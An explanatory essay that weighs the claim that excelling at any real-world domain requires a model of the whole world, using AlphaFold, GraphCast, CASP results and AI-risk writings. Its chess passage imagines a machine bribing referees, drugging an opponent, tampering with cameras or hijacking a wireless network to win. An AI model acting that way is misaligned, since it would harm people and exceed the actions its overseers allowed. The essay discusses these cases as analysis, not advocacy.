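# AlphaFold, AI weather models and the claim that real-world skill requires modeling the whole world

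## The claim that real-world skill requires modeling the whole world

The whole-world argument is the claim that no AI system can excel at any real-world domain without a model of the world at large. A domain here is a field of work as its practitioners do it, such as weather forecasting or drug discovery. The claim matters to writers on AI risk because they fear AI that understands people, computers and its own situation. If the claim is true, nobody can build a superb medical AI without giving it that understanding too.

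Some well-known systems seem to be counterexamples to this claim. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, far more accurately than earlier computer methods did. GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, forecasts global weather and beat the leading physics-based model on most of the measures its makers tested. Both are narrow systems, built and trained for one kind of input and output, and knowledge of banks or hospitals has no obvious use in either. Whether they refute the claim depends on the version, since its proponents have made much stronger and weaker ones.

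### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Real problems are entangled with the rest of reality. Almost anything can affect them.
2. The best solution to a real problem may therefore run through any part of the world, including parts that look irrelevant at the outset.
3. A system that excels finds the best solutions or comes close, so it must model every part of the world through which they could run.

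Here, a world model means an internal representation that a system can use to predict how some part of the world will behave. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators, video generators and several other things called world models, and adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment. The argument concludes that an AI must model every part of the world, though not down to every atom.

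Arbital's *Real-world domain*, an entry in a now-defunct online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, defends the first two premises. It distinguishes "realistic" domains from the real-world domain, which contains every option that reality offers. Driving a robotic car is realistic because the car must react in real time with imperfect sensors, a deer may wander onto the road, and a tire may blow out. An ordinary robot driver handles all of this by steering, accelerating and braking. If it instead ran a hedge fund and used the profits to hire a human driver, it would be acting in the real-world domain because of its wider range of options, not because the road was messier.

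Chess works the same way. Within the rules, a player wins by making good moves. A player in a real room can also pull faces to distract the opponent, pick the move most likely to fool this particular person, offer candy or a future win as a bribe, drug a drink, swap two pieces while nobody is looking, pay off the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. At the extreme, a machine might turn a badly designed circuit into a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter program to win the game. It might also skip the game and find another way to get whatever winning was supposed to bring.

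Researchers once used an evolutionary search program, which varies designs and keeps the ones that score best, to produce a clock circuit. The program arranged the transistors into a radio instead. People cite the case as evidence that solutions can depend on unexpected parts of the world, and it is good evidence for that. But it is a problem for the third premise, because the program found a solution that used radio waves without having a model of them or of anything else.

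Everything on the chess list is also an action. The list concerns steering, which means choosing actions to bring about an outcome, and a program that can only output chess moves cannot bribe anyone, however capable it is. For a system that predicts, the matching worry is which facts might bear on the right answer. Philosophers have argued over this since the 1980s as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a robot that takes a tea-cup from a cupboard. The robot has to update its record of where the cup is and can leave the room temperature alone, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, it has to update the spoon's location too. The problem is how the robot can determine which of its beliefs to check. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held in 1983 that one cannot limit these in advance, because anything could be relevant.

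The same encyclopedia entry gives the skeptics' observation that AI's older successes came in areas like chess, where the set of possibly relevant facts is fixed and known beforehand. AlphaFold and GraphCast also have fixed inputs, but their engineers had to decide what to leave out, because nothing limits what can affect a protein or a storm the way the rules of chess limit what matters in the game. If the results are good anyway, then some parts of nature can be modeled separately from the rest more easily than the first premise would suggest. The argument also has a logical gap, because the fact that anything *could* matter does not imply that everything *does*, or that a system must model all of it to do well.

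### Versions of the claim

The most sweeping version comes from *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong. According to the essay, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and general intelligence cannot be confined to particular domains. The essay's example is mathematics, whose fields deal with objects that behave so differently from one another that a system able to invent a new field would already have the machinery for inventing deception, while a system unable to do so would not be much use. One commenter replied that people had once thought logic, planning, strategic games, language and art each required some core of generality, but that each had turned out to be divisible into separate parts, as other technologies are. That record does not prove that the next ability will be divisible too, but it puts the burden of proof on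 anyone who claims it will not be.

A more careful version of the claim makes it a matter of degree. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international moratorium on frontier AI development, describes the facts of medicine as "shadows cast by a larger world". It argues that an AI cannot get *arbitrarily* better at medicine without starting to infer that world. But it concedes that one could have a weak AI translate medical papers into a special-purpose language that holds only the medical facts, with no trace of the papers' human authors, and train a second AI on the result. Such a system might yield cures for cancer and many disorders of aging before the first warning sign appeared. MIRI still regards the project as extremely dangerous and would rather nobody tried it.

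AlphaFold does not contradict a claim about the limit of real-world skill, since we would expect to see very good narrow tools short of that limit. But no existing system could count against such a claim, because however well a narrow AI performs, a defender can answer that it is still short of the limit.

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger contrasted reasoning about the physical world with the reasoning of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He called AlphaGo an impressive reasoner, but it considers only sequences of board positions, never sequences of states of the physical universe. The universe is too complex to simulate in full, so anything that reasons about it efficiently has to model it at several levels of detail and keep choosing which level and which features deserve attention. Bensinger thinks the habits of mind behind those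 choices must themselves be general. His claim can at least be checked, because he named some abilities that he expects people to automate only with general reasoners, if ever. They include open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating room and matching smart humans in one hard science "across all the scientific work humans do in that field".

Bensinger suspects that a narrow system could do these things in principle. He claims that in practice engineers will find general reasoners first, much as evolution happened to produce general intelligence in humans before it produced any specialist in physics. This is a forecast about the order of inventions rather than a statement about necessity. That makes it easier to defend, but it no longer supports the words "no AI can". To refute it, a narrow system would have to do all the work of some hard science before a general system did. Predicting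 protein shapes, however accurately, isn't enough because it is only one part of the work of one science.

In late 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and MIRI's co-founder, discussed AlphaFold in a written debate about what it would take to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky said it would take, among other things, throwing away old generalizations and finding new ways to represent the question, across fields where nobody could supply a billion training examples. He asked why a system that could do all that would not also notice that the world contains humans. Ngo suggested that something like AlphaFold does only a very small share of this work. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that it lacks the concepts, the machinery to invent them and the machinery to use them. Ngo found that fairly persuasive, but expected people to get more and more out of narrow systems by combining them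 cleverly.

Yudkowsky also granted that some tasks need shallower thinking than they seemed to, and gave Go as an example. He said one might as easily have guessed self-driving cars beforehand. If nobody can tell in advance which tasks need deep thought about the whole world, it is too easy to decide, once a machine has done a task, that the task never needed it.

### A proof about agents

One part of the third premise has a mathematical counterpart. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent good at reaching many different goals over many steps must have a predictive model of its environment.

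Their environment is a finite set of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal is a series of sub-goals, and n is the largest number of sub-goals in a series that the agent can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one: on every goal of up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then compute an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

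|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method offers the agent either-or goals. The agent's first move shows which alternative it has the better chance of reaching, and enough of these choices give an estimate of the transition probability. For a transition with P = 0.5 and a flawless agent (δ = 0), 51 sub-goals are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.1, and 201 are enough to estimate it to within 0.05. The team also tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some of them. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to less general agents.

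The theorem supports the idea that skill comes with a world model, but it doesn't show that the model must cover the whole world. The model it guarantees is of the agent's own environment, so an agent whose environment is a Go board has a model of a Go board. The theorem also concerns agents that steer their environment over several steps. Richens and colleagues proved separately that if an agent optimizes only the immediate result of its next action, its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities, so it can be optimal without any world model. A system like AlphaFold does even less steering, since it only outputs a prediction. The paper cites a later version of AlphaFold and GNoME, a Google DeepMind system for finding new materials, as AIs that solve prediction tasks in domains that people cannot yet model.

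### The counterexample

One argument against this claim uses AlphaFold and GraphCast as counterexamples. They excel at protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, which are both real-world domains, but neither has a model of the world at large.

The counterexample is meant to refute the third premise, the step from "solutions may run through anything" to "the system must model everything". Someone who accepts it can still agree that real-world domains are entangled with the rest of the world. Proteins work in crowded cells, for example, and ships and farms send heat and moisture into the air. Since the whole-world argument is about *any* real-world domain, one sound counterexample would refute it.

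Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and treat AlphaFold as the example AI development should follow. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem, and the finding that training one network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. They expect an AI that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry to lose to a protein specialist at proteins, unless part of it specializes in them. AlphaFold would still be a counterexample if a generalist could match it, because the counterexample requires only that a specialist can be excellent. The team, which includes the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, also recommends world models for planning and for adapting quickly to new tasks.

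We can fairly infer from the data their makers gave them that neither system has a model of the world at large. The argument is weaker earlier, in its use of the words "domain" and "excel". Goldfeder and colleagues credit AlphaFold with a new standard of accuracy "in that domain", meaning the prediction of protein structures. A biologist would more likely call that a subtask, which is one step within a field of work, with defined inputs and a defined output. Knowing how such systems succeed at a subtask helps clarify what that success amounts to.

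### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as today's temperatures at points on a grid. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each sum (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's numbers are the output. Large networks have millions or billions of weights. If the weights are random, the output is nonsense.

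Training is the search for better weights. Engineers run the network on examples for which they have the ground truth, the measured or agreed answer, and a loss function turns the gap between output and truth into a single number. A common choice is the average of the squared errors. If a network forecasts 14, 17 and 21 degrees for three towns and the thermometers read 15, 17 and 19, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, their squares are 1, 0 and 4, and the loss is 5/3, or about 1.7. The training program then works out for each weight w whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss L, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

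new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this many thousands or millions of times.

A network can also lower its loss by memorizing the examples, which doesn't help with new cases. Engineers therefore keep some examples out of training and score the finished network on those alone, which is called a held-out test. For weather, they can train on older years and test on a later one. A good score shows that the network learned something that carries over to new cases of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about cases that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the ones in training.

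Training favors only what lowers the loss, so a network learns about the wider world only as far as doing so improves the output it is trained to produce. But a fact missing from the inputs can still help if it leaves traces in them. A forecasting network that isn't given soil moisture can pick up part of its effect from the temperature and humidity near the ground. Such traces are the shadows MIRI describes, and for many purposes they may be all that the task requires.

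### What it means to excel at a domain

A weather office's computers produce an artifact, meaning the scored output of a subtask. In this case it is a grid of forecast temperatures that anyone can later compare with thermometer readings. The forecasters' job is much larger. They judge which model to trust that day, spot broken instruments, phone the local emergency manager, and word warnings so that people will heed them. The office exists for an outcome beyond this work, which is that fewer people drown and fewer aircraft fly into storms.

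"Excelling at weather forecasting" can mean producing the best artifact, doing the whole job, or achieving the outcome that the job exists for. The whole-world argument is far more plausible for outcomes than for artifacts. Keeping people safe from floods may depend on budgets, roads, rumors and the politics of levees, and Arbital's robot driver with the hedge fund was pursuing an outcome by any means available. Bensinger's threshold, all the scientific work in a field, concerns the whole job, while the famous results of AlphaFold and GraphCast concern artifacts. Much of the dispute comes from people on both sides switching between these meanings without noticing. Enthusiasts describe a better grid of temperatures as mastery of weather, and when a machine does what experts had spent decades attempting, skeptics reply that it was never the real job. Whether success with an artifact refutes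 any form of the argument is discussed after the evidence.

Four questions help describe what each system did: what goes in, what comes out and how people score it, what people supply beforehand, and what they do afterward. A short list of inputs shows how much of the world the designers left out. Scoring matters because a system can excel only at what somebody measures, and a loss function or a test may reward something a little different from what practitioners need. People may have chosen the problem and gathered and cleaned decades of measurements before the system runs, and they may still have to decide which outputs to believe and what to do about them. If people supply the knowledge of the wider world, the system's success does not show that the work as a whole can be done without that knowledge.

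The last question is whether a narrow system stays accurate when facts outside its inputs matter, which is the most direct test of the third premise. If its accuracy drops, those facts were entangled with its task and it did worse without them; otherwise, it did not need to model them. For example, a large volcanic eruption can cool the earth's surface for a year or more. A network that receives only wind, temperature, pressure and humidity has no information about the eruption beyond the changes it makes in the air.

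## AlphaFold 2: predicting a protein's shape from its sequence

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. A cell links them in the order that a gene specifies, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape. Much of what a protein can do depends on that shape. Hemoglobin, for example, carries oxygen in the blood, and kinesin moves large molecules inside the cell.

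Nielsen (2023) points out in *How is AI impacting science?* that biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids from a genome for a few cents. Measuring the protein's shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, a common method, researchers purify the protein, get it to crystallize, pass X-rays through the crystal, and work out where the atoms are from how the rays scatter. A single structure could take months or years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021), which introduced AlphaFold 2. By 2021, researchers knew the sequences of billions of proteins but had determined the structures of only about 100,000 unique ones.

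For decades people tried to calculate the shape from the sequence instead. One approach was to simulate the forces between the atoms. This was difficult even for proteins of moderate size, because it takes an enormous amount of computation and the forces are hard to model accurately. The other approach was to look for clues in the evolutionary history of proteins, and AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on such clues.

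### Clues from evolution

Related proteins in different species usually fold into much the same shape, even when their sequences have diverged. AlphaFold 2 therefore begins by using standard search programs to find relatives of the input sequence in databases. The programs line up the sequences so that matching positions share a column, producing a multiple sequence alignment. The team itself built one of the databases, which contains 2.2 billion sequences sorted into about 66 million families.

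Here is a toy alignment of four related proteins, each six amino acids long:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | M | K | L | G | E | A |
| Species B | M | K | V | G | E | S |
| Species C | M | E | L | G | K | S |
| Species D | M | E | V | G | K | A |

Positions 2 and 5 always change together. Wherever position 2 has a K, position 5 has an E, and the other way round. Mutual information measures how much one column reveals about another:

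I = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of sequences with letter x in the first column, p(y) is the same for letter y in the second column, and p(x, y) is the share with both. For positions 2 and 5, the pair K–E occurs in half of the sequences. If the columns were unrelated, we would expect it in ½ × ½ = ¼ of them. The ratio is 2, and its logarithm is 1. The pair E–K gives the same result, so the mutual information is I = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. For positions 2 and 3, each of the four possible pairs occurs once. Every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0. The letters at positions 1 and 4 never change, so they carry no information about any other column.

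K stands for lysine, which has a positive charge, and E for glutamate, which has a negative one. If the two touch in the folded protein, they attract each other and help hold it together. A mutation that turns the K into an E puts two negative charges side by side and makes the fold less stable. A second mutation, from E to K at the other position, restores the attraction. Organisms with only one of the two changes tend to leave fewer descendants, so the species alive today mostly have both or neither. This pattern, called co-evolution, suggests that positions 2 and 5 are close together in the folded protein even though they are three steps apart on the chain.

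Four sequences are far too few to show this. Two unrelated columns that each split two and two match perfectly by luck one time in three. With twenty sequences split evenly, the chance falls below one in 90,000. In real proteins, positions that don't touch can also vary together, because related species inherit many letters from the same ancestor or because both positions touch a third. Earlier programs corrected for this with hand-designed statistics. Jumper's team had the network learn its own way of processing the alignment, partly by hiding or changing random letters and training it to restore them.

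AlphaFold 2's accuracy depends on related sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that it falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond about 100 adds little. Leaving out either of two large databases of sequences collected from soil, seawater and other environments lowered accuracy by less than one point on a 100-point scale. Leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points on average, and by more than 20 for a few proteins.

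### From the alignment to coordinates

The network works on two tables at once. One holds the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue (an amino acid at a particular position in the chain). The other, called the pair representation, holds a list of numbers for every pair of residues that come to describe how the two relate in space. The network can also use the structures of a few close relatives if researchers have already solved them.

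Both tables pass through 48 blocks of calculation. In each block, the network multiplies features of two alignment columns row by row, adds up the products over all the sequences, and uses the result to update the pair table's entry for those two positions. These sums can capture the same pattern as the mutual information in the toy example. The pair table also influences how the network compares positions within the alignment, so a tentative estimate of the shape can change how the network uses the evolutionary evidence.

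The pair entries also have to agree with one another. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 ångströms apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter.) The network therefore updates each pair using triangles. In simplified form, the update to the entry for residues i and j is

Σₖ aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ

where k runs over all the residues, and a and b are numbers that the network computes from the entries for the other two sides of each triangle. Nobody programmed the rule about distances into this step. The design just makes it easy for the network to combine the three sides, and training does the rest.

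A second part, the structure module, converts the tables into a shape. It treats every residue as a small rigid triangle with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and rotates each one in repeated steps. During these steps it lets the chain break, so that each region can move without dragging its neighbors along. Afterwards a conventional physics program adjusts the bonds to remove impossible geometry, but this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

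The network then feeds its output back in and runs again, which the team called recycling. To see how the predicted shape developed, the researchers trained extra structure modules to read out a shape after every block, giving 192 shapes over four passes. For a bacterial protein called LmrP, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the pieces many times and needed nearly its full depth.

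Along with the coordinates, AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score predicts how well the distances around that residue will match the experimental structure. On 10,795 protein chains released after the training data, average confidence had a correlation of 0.76 with measured accuracy. Users can therefore see which parts of a prediction to distrust, even though a wrong structure can look as detailed as a correct one.

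The network has 93 million weights, according to Nielsen. Its main training data came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures, which by his count held about 170,000 at the time. The team trained the network on structures released by the end of April 2018, then used it to predict shapes for some 350,000 sequences without known structures. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. The first stage of training took about a week on 128 processor cores, and fine-tuning took another four days.

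### The blind test of 2020

Claims to have solved structure prediction go back at least to the 1990s, and a modeler who already knows the structures can easily pick examples that make a method look good. In 1994 researchers set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to prevent such selection. Every two years the organizers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are about to publish. Teams submit predictions before anyone outside those laboratories has seen the structures, and independent assessors score them.

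The usual score is the global distance test, or GDT. An assessor lays the predicted backbone over the measured one and counts the percentage of residues that land within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A model with 70% of its residues within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 87.5. Through the 2010s the winners typically scored between 30 and 50 on the hardest proteins, those with few known relatives of similar structure.

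AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth round, CASP14, in the summer of 2020. Its median score was 92.4 over all the proteins and 87 in the hardest category. Jumper and colleagues also reported the median error in the position of the backbone, measured over the best-fitting 95% of residues. It was 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 ångströms for the next best of the 146 entries. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The errors over all atoms were 1.5 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 3.5 for the next best entry.

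AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the CASP contest. Its median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in the training data. This figure covers whole chains, which are harder to predict than the separate sections that CASP scores. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

AlphaFold 2 excelled at a subtask that specialists had chosen in advance and scored themselves. However, the test covers only atomic coordinates, and only for proteins whose structures researchers were able to determine.

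### Structure prediction in 2026

Since then, there has been little left to gain in predicting the shapes of single proteins. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best prediction submitted for each target in the 2024 round had the right overall fold, even where most teams struggled, and calls progress since 2022 "subtle". Most of the groups that described their methods used AlphaFold 2, and nearly half used its successor, AlphaFold 3. They improved on the standard versions by finding more related sequences for the alignment, choosing which stretch of the protein's sequence to feed in, and generating many candidate structures. Choosing the best candidate remained a common weakness.

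Proteins that work in groups are harder to predict. More than 30% of the multi-protein targets in 2024 were very difficult, and each team got only about a quarter of those right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Antibodies bound to their targets were the hardest. The competition's organizers, CASP (2026), described the overall results as a "performance plateau" and filled the 2026 round with targets that deep learning still predicts badly, including immune complexes, proteins in cell membranes, proteins with few known relatives, and proteins that take more than one shape.

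Teams presented the results of that round, CASP17, in Rome at the end of November 2026. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins and for protein complexes overall. Their system runs several prediction programs side by side, gives them additional evolutionary data, and picks the best candidate structure. The ranking doesn't show how much accuracy changed, but the method closely resembles that of the leading groups two years earlier, and it uses no knowledge of anything beyond biological molecules.

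General-purpose AI is a useful comparison because it is trained on far more information about the rest of the world. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested twelve coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on proteins from the 2024 round, with a time limit and a ban on using other neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT score of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a similar known structure, but scored less than half as well where a search found no such structure.

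That is far better than most people would have expected of programs not built for the job. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang suspects that the programs partly remember the answers, because recent models seem to have trained on large amounts of biological data. Either way, the specialist is still ahead on the hard cases, so a broad model of the world evidently can't replace a good model of proteins in this subtask.

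### Whether it learned physics

AlphaFold 2 could be accurate because it learned something about why proteins fold, or because it became extremely good at matching new sequences to familiar patterns. Which explanation is right affects how far researchers can trust it on unfamiliar proteins, and bears on what kind of world model, if any, it contains.

Memorization alone does not explain the results. Nielsen describes tests in which outside researchers retrained OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2. The researchers sorted known proteins by the overall arrangement of their parts, removed 95% of these arrangements from the training set, and retrained the network from scratch. It was still about as accurate as the first AlphaFold, which was the best system in the world in 2018. A network trained on just 1,000 randomly chosen structures did slightly better, and one trained on 10,000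 came close to the full version.

James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov made the stronger claim in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022) that the network had learned an approximate energy function. An energy function assigns an energy to every possible arrangement of a chain, and proteins tend to settle into arrangements with low energy. Finding such an arrangement is hard partly because a chain has far too many to try them all. On their account, the alignment solves this search problem by giving the network roughly the right arrangement, which the network then refines using the learned energy function.

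To test this, they removed the alignment and gave AlphaFold 2 only a single sequence and a candidate structure, which might be good or bad. The network's output and confidence ranked the candidates by quality as well as the best methods designed for the purpose. Since the network had no relatives to compare, its output and confidence must have reflected how well the sequence suited the structure. Two other findings fit this account. Accuracy barely improves beyond 100 relatives, and Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that AlphaFold can predict a small fraction of natural proteins well without an alignment.

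A real energy function should do more than rank candidates, though. If a protein switches between two stable folds, the function should assign low energy to both. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter ran AlphaFold 2 on 98 such proteins in *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching* (2022). In 94% of the predictions, it produced one of the two known folds and missed the other, often with fairly high confidence. They concluded that it was recognizing the most probable shape rather than modeling the physics of the alternatives.

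Single mutations are another weak point. Changing one amino acid can make a protein unstable, and an energy function should reflect that change. In *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability and function* (2023), Marina Pak and colleagues compared the network's confidence before and after a mutation with laboratory measurements of stability and found little or no correlation. In *AlphaFold2 can predict single-mutation effects* (2023), John McBride and colleagues instead measured how much the predicted structure bends near the mutation, and found that on average this tracked the bending in experimental structures. The network seems to have some information about where a mutation disturbs the shape, but much less about whether the protein will remain stable.

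One of the 2024 targets was a piece that researchers had cut from a long viral protein, containing one complete folding unit and part of the next. In nature the partial unit belongs to a helix, and most teams predicted a helix sticking out from the rest. In the measured structure, it had folded back and joined a flat sheet in the complete unit. Yuan and colleagues think that the cut itself caused the change, and that current methods missed it because they respond too little to cuts and mutations. Related natural proteins would only have been misleading here, since none of them has the cut.

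From this evidence, I think the network has learned rules about which shapes suit which sequences, and that these rules apply well beyond its training examples. But they describe the structures that end up in the Protein Data Bank, not the general physics of chains of atoms.

The same rules explain how AlphaFold 2 can predict a shape correctly when its input lacks relevant facts. The network receives no information about the metals and small molecules around a protein, yet it placed the atoms of a zinc-binding site correctly and gave accurate models of proteins that fold only around a heme group, the iron-containing molecule that gives blood its color. The sequence indicates that a metal or small molecule belongs there, and similar proteins in the archive nearly always have it. Jumper and colleagues found the network much less accurate when a protein's shape depends mostly on other protein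 chains, since the sequence of one chain then reveals little about its shape. The rest of the cell therefore affects a protein's shape, but for most proteins the sequence and its relatives contain enough evidence of that effect to predict the shape.

### Whether evolution made the problem easy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose debate with Richard Ngo touched on AlphaFold, has argued that its success was predictable. Proteins in living things fold reliably, and evolution has repeatedly found useful new ones through small random changes. It could hardly have done so if the relation between sequence and shape were chaotic, so the relation must be regular enough for a machine to learn with enough data and computing power. If this is right, AlphaFold 2 should not surprise anyone who believes the whole-world argument, because protein folding was always one of the easier real-world problems.

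The argument generalizes too quickly from the proteins that exist to protein folding in general. In standard simplified models, finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard: nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Life uses only a tiny, very orderly share of the possible sequences, built from a few thousand families of folds. Evolution had billions of years and an immense number of organisms in which to find them, so its success is little evidence of how much computation a shortcut would take. On this view, AlphaFold 2 works because evolution had already eliminated the hard cases, and because the archive and the alignments contain the results of a huge amount of earlier work.

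This objection is right about the scope of the achievement, and the cut viral protein is the kind of failure it predicts, but it is less convincing against the claim that natural proteins are tractable. A protein doesn't repeat its evolutionary history to fold. Many fold by themselves in seconds or less, so a quick physical route to the answer exists for these sequences. Simulating that route can still take enormous amounts of computation, as decades of attempts showed, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't explain why a network should find a way that takes less. The OpenFold tests help more with that, because they show that the regularities are strong enough to learn from a few thousand examples.

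Both accounts also suggest why a narrow system could predict protein shapes so well. An organism's temperature, diet and surroundings vary, so a protein that folded properly only under very particular conditions would be of little use to it. Natural selection has therefore favored proteins that fold dependably despite this variation, which has partly separated folding from the rest of the world. This weakens the premise that real problems are always deeply entangled with everything else, but it gives no reason to expect other problems to be separable when nothing has selected for that.

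### The rest of structural biology

Structural biologists study the shapes of biological molecules. They choose which proteins to spend years on, work out how to make and purify them, determine their shapes, and design experiments to find out what each shape does, how it moves, and what changes when the protein meets another molecule, such as a drug. AlphaFold 2 takes over one step, determining the shape, and speeds up some of the others. For example, crystallographers need a rough model of a protein to interpret their X-ray data, and a prediction can often serve as that model. In *Present Impact of AlphaFold2 Revolution on Structural Biology*, Goulet and Cambillau (2022) called AlphaFold 2 an essential step in any structural biology project, working together with experiments.

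Several biologists told Nielsen much the same thing, that "no-one would take an AlphaFold prediction as true on its own", but that it can save months of work as a starting point. Nielsen also cites a comparison of 904 human proteins in which AlphaFold's structures were usually more accurate than experimental ones from nuclear magnetic resonance, which infers distances between atoms from their response to magnetic fields. When a prediction and an experiment disagree, deciding which to believe still takes someone who understands how each can be wrong.

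People also did most of the work that made the predictions possible. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) has collected experimental structures since 1971, and PDB-101's *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB* credits them with making today's prediction methods possible. At three months each, the roughly 100,000 unique proteins solved by 2021 would have taken 25,000 years of work. Even so, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Google DeepMind has since released predictions for about 215 million proteins without running any new experiments.

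The OpenFold results suggest that a much smaller archive might have been enough to train the network. But OpenFold's 10,000 structures were a random sample of everything that laboratories around the world had solved, checked and deposited in a common format over half a century. Few other fields have an archive like that. The alignments drew on a separate effort to sequence genomes, and CASP depended on laboratories willing to hold back their newest structures until the predictions had been submitted.

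## AlphaFold 3 and drug discovery

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. AlphaFold 2 couldn't predict how they attach because it takes in only protein sequences and outputs only protein atoms. In 2024 Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the combined shape of proteins and the DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules bound to them. A molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand, and programs that predict the two together are called co-folding models.

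### From single proteins to complexes

AlphaFold 2 treats each amino acid as a rigid triangle, an approach that doesn't work for drug molecules because their structures vary so much. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes a network that outputs the position of every atom directly. The user enters the sequences of the proteins, DNA and RNA, plus a line of text listing each ligand's atoms and bonds. Synthetic drugs have no evolutionary relatives, so the team made the network rely less on evolution. Four blocks of calculation process the alignment of related sequences, down from 48 in AlphaFold 2, while the table of residue pairs still passes through 48.

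A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then produces the coordinates. In training, the program takes the atom positions x of a known structure and shifts them by random noise of size σ. The network receives the noisy positions and has to estimate the original ones. In simplified form, its loss is

|D(x + σε) − x|²

where ε is a set of random numbers and D is the network's estimate. When σ is small, the network has to learn local details such as bond lengths. When σ is large, it has to learn how the whole complex fits together.

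To predict a new structure, the program starts with the atoms in random positions and removes the noise in steps. At each step the network estimates the clean positions x̂, and the program moves the atoms part of the way there:

new x = x̂ + (σ′/σ) × (x − x̂)

Here σ is the current noise level and σ′ is the next, lower one. Suppose an atom is at 12 ångströms along some axis, the network's estimate is 4, and the noise level halves. The atom moves to 4 + ½ × 8 = 8, and the network makes a new estimate from the slightly less noisy positions. The real program also adds a little fresh noise along the way. Jumping straight to the first estimate would work badly, because a network trained on squared error outputs the average of all the plausible answers. If a ligand could sit at either end of a groove, the average is in the middle, where it may not fit. Small steps let the ligand settle at one end.

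AlphaFold 3 generates different structures from different random starts. Abramson and colleagues usually generated 25 and kept the one with the highest confidence score. The output has sharp detail even where the network has little information, so a floppy stretch of protein could appear as a well-defined fold that doesn't exist. The team reduced this problem by adding to the training data predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, which draws such stretches as long, loose loops.

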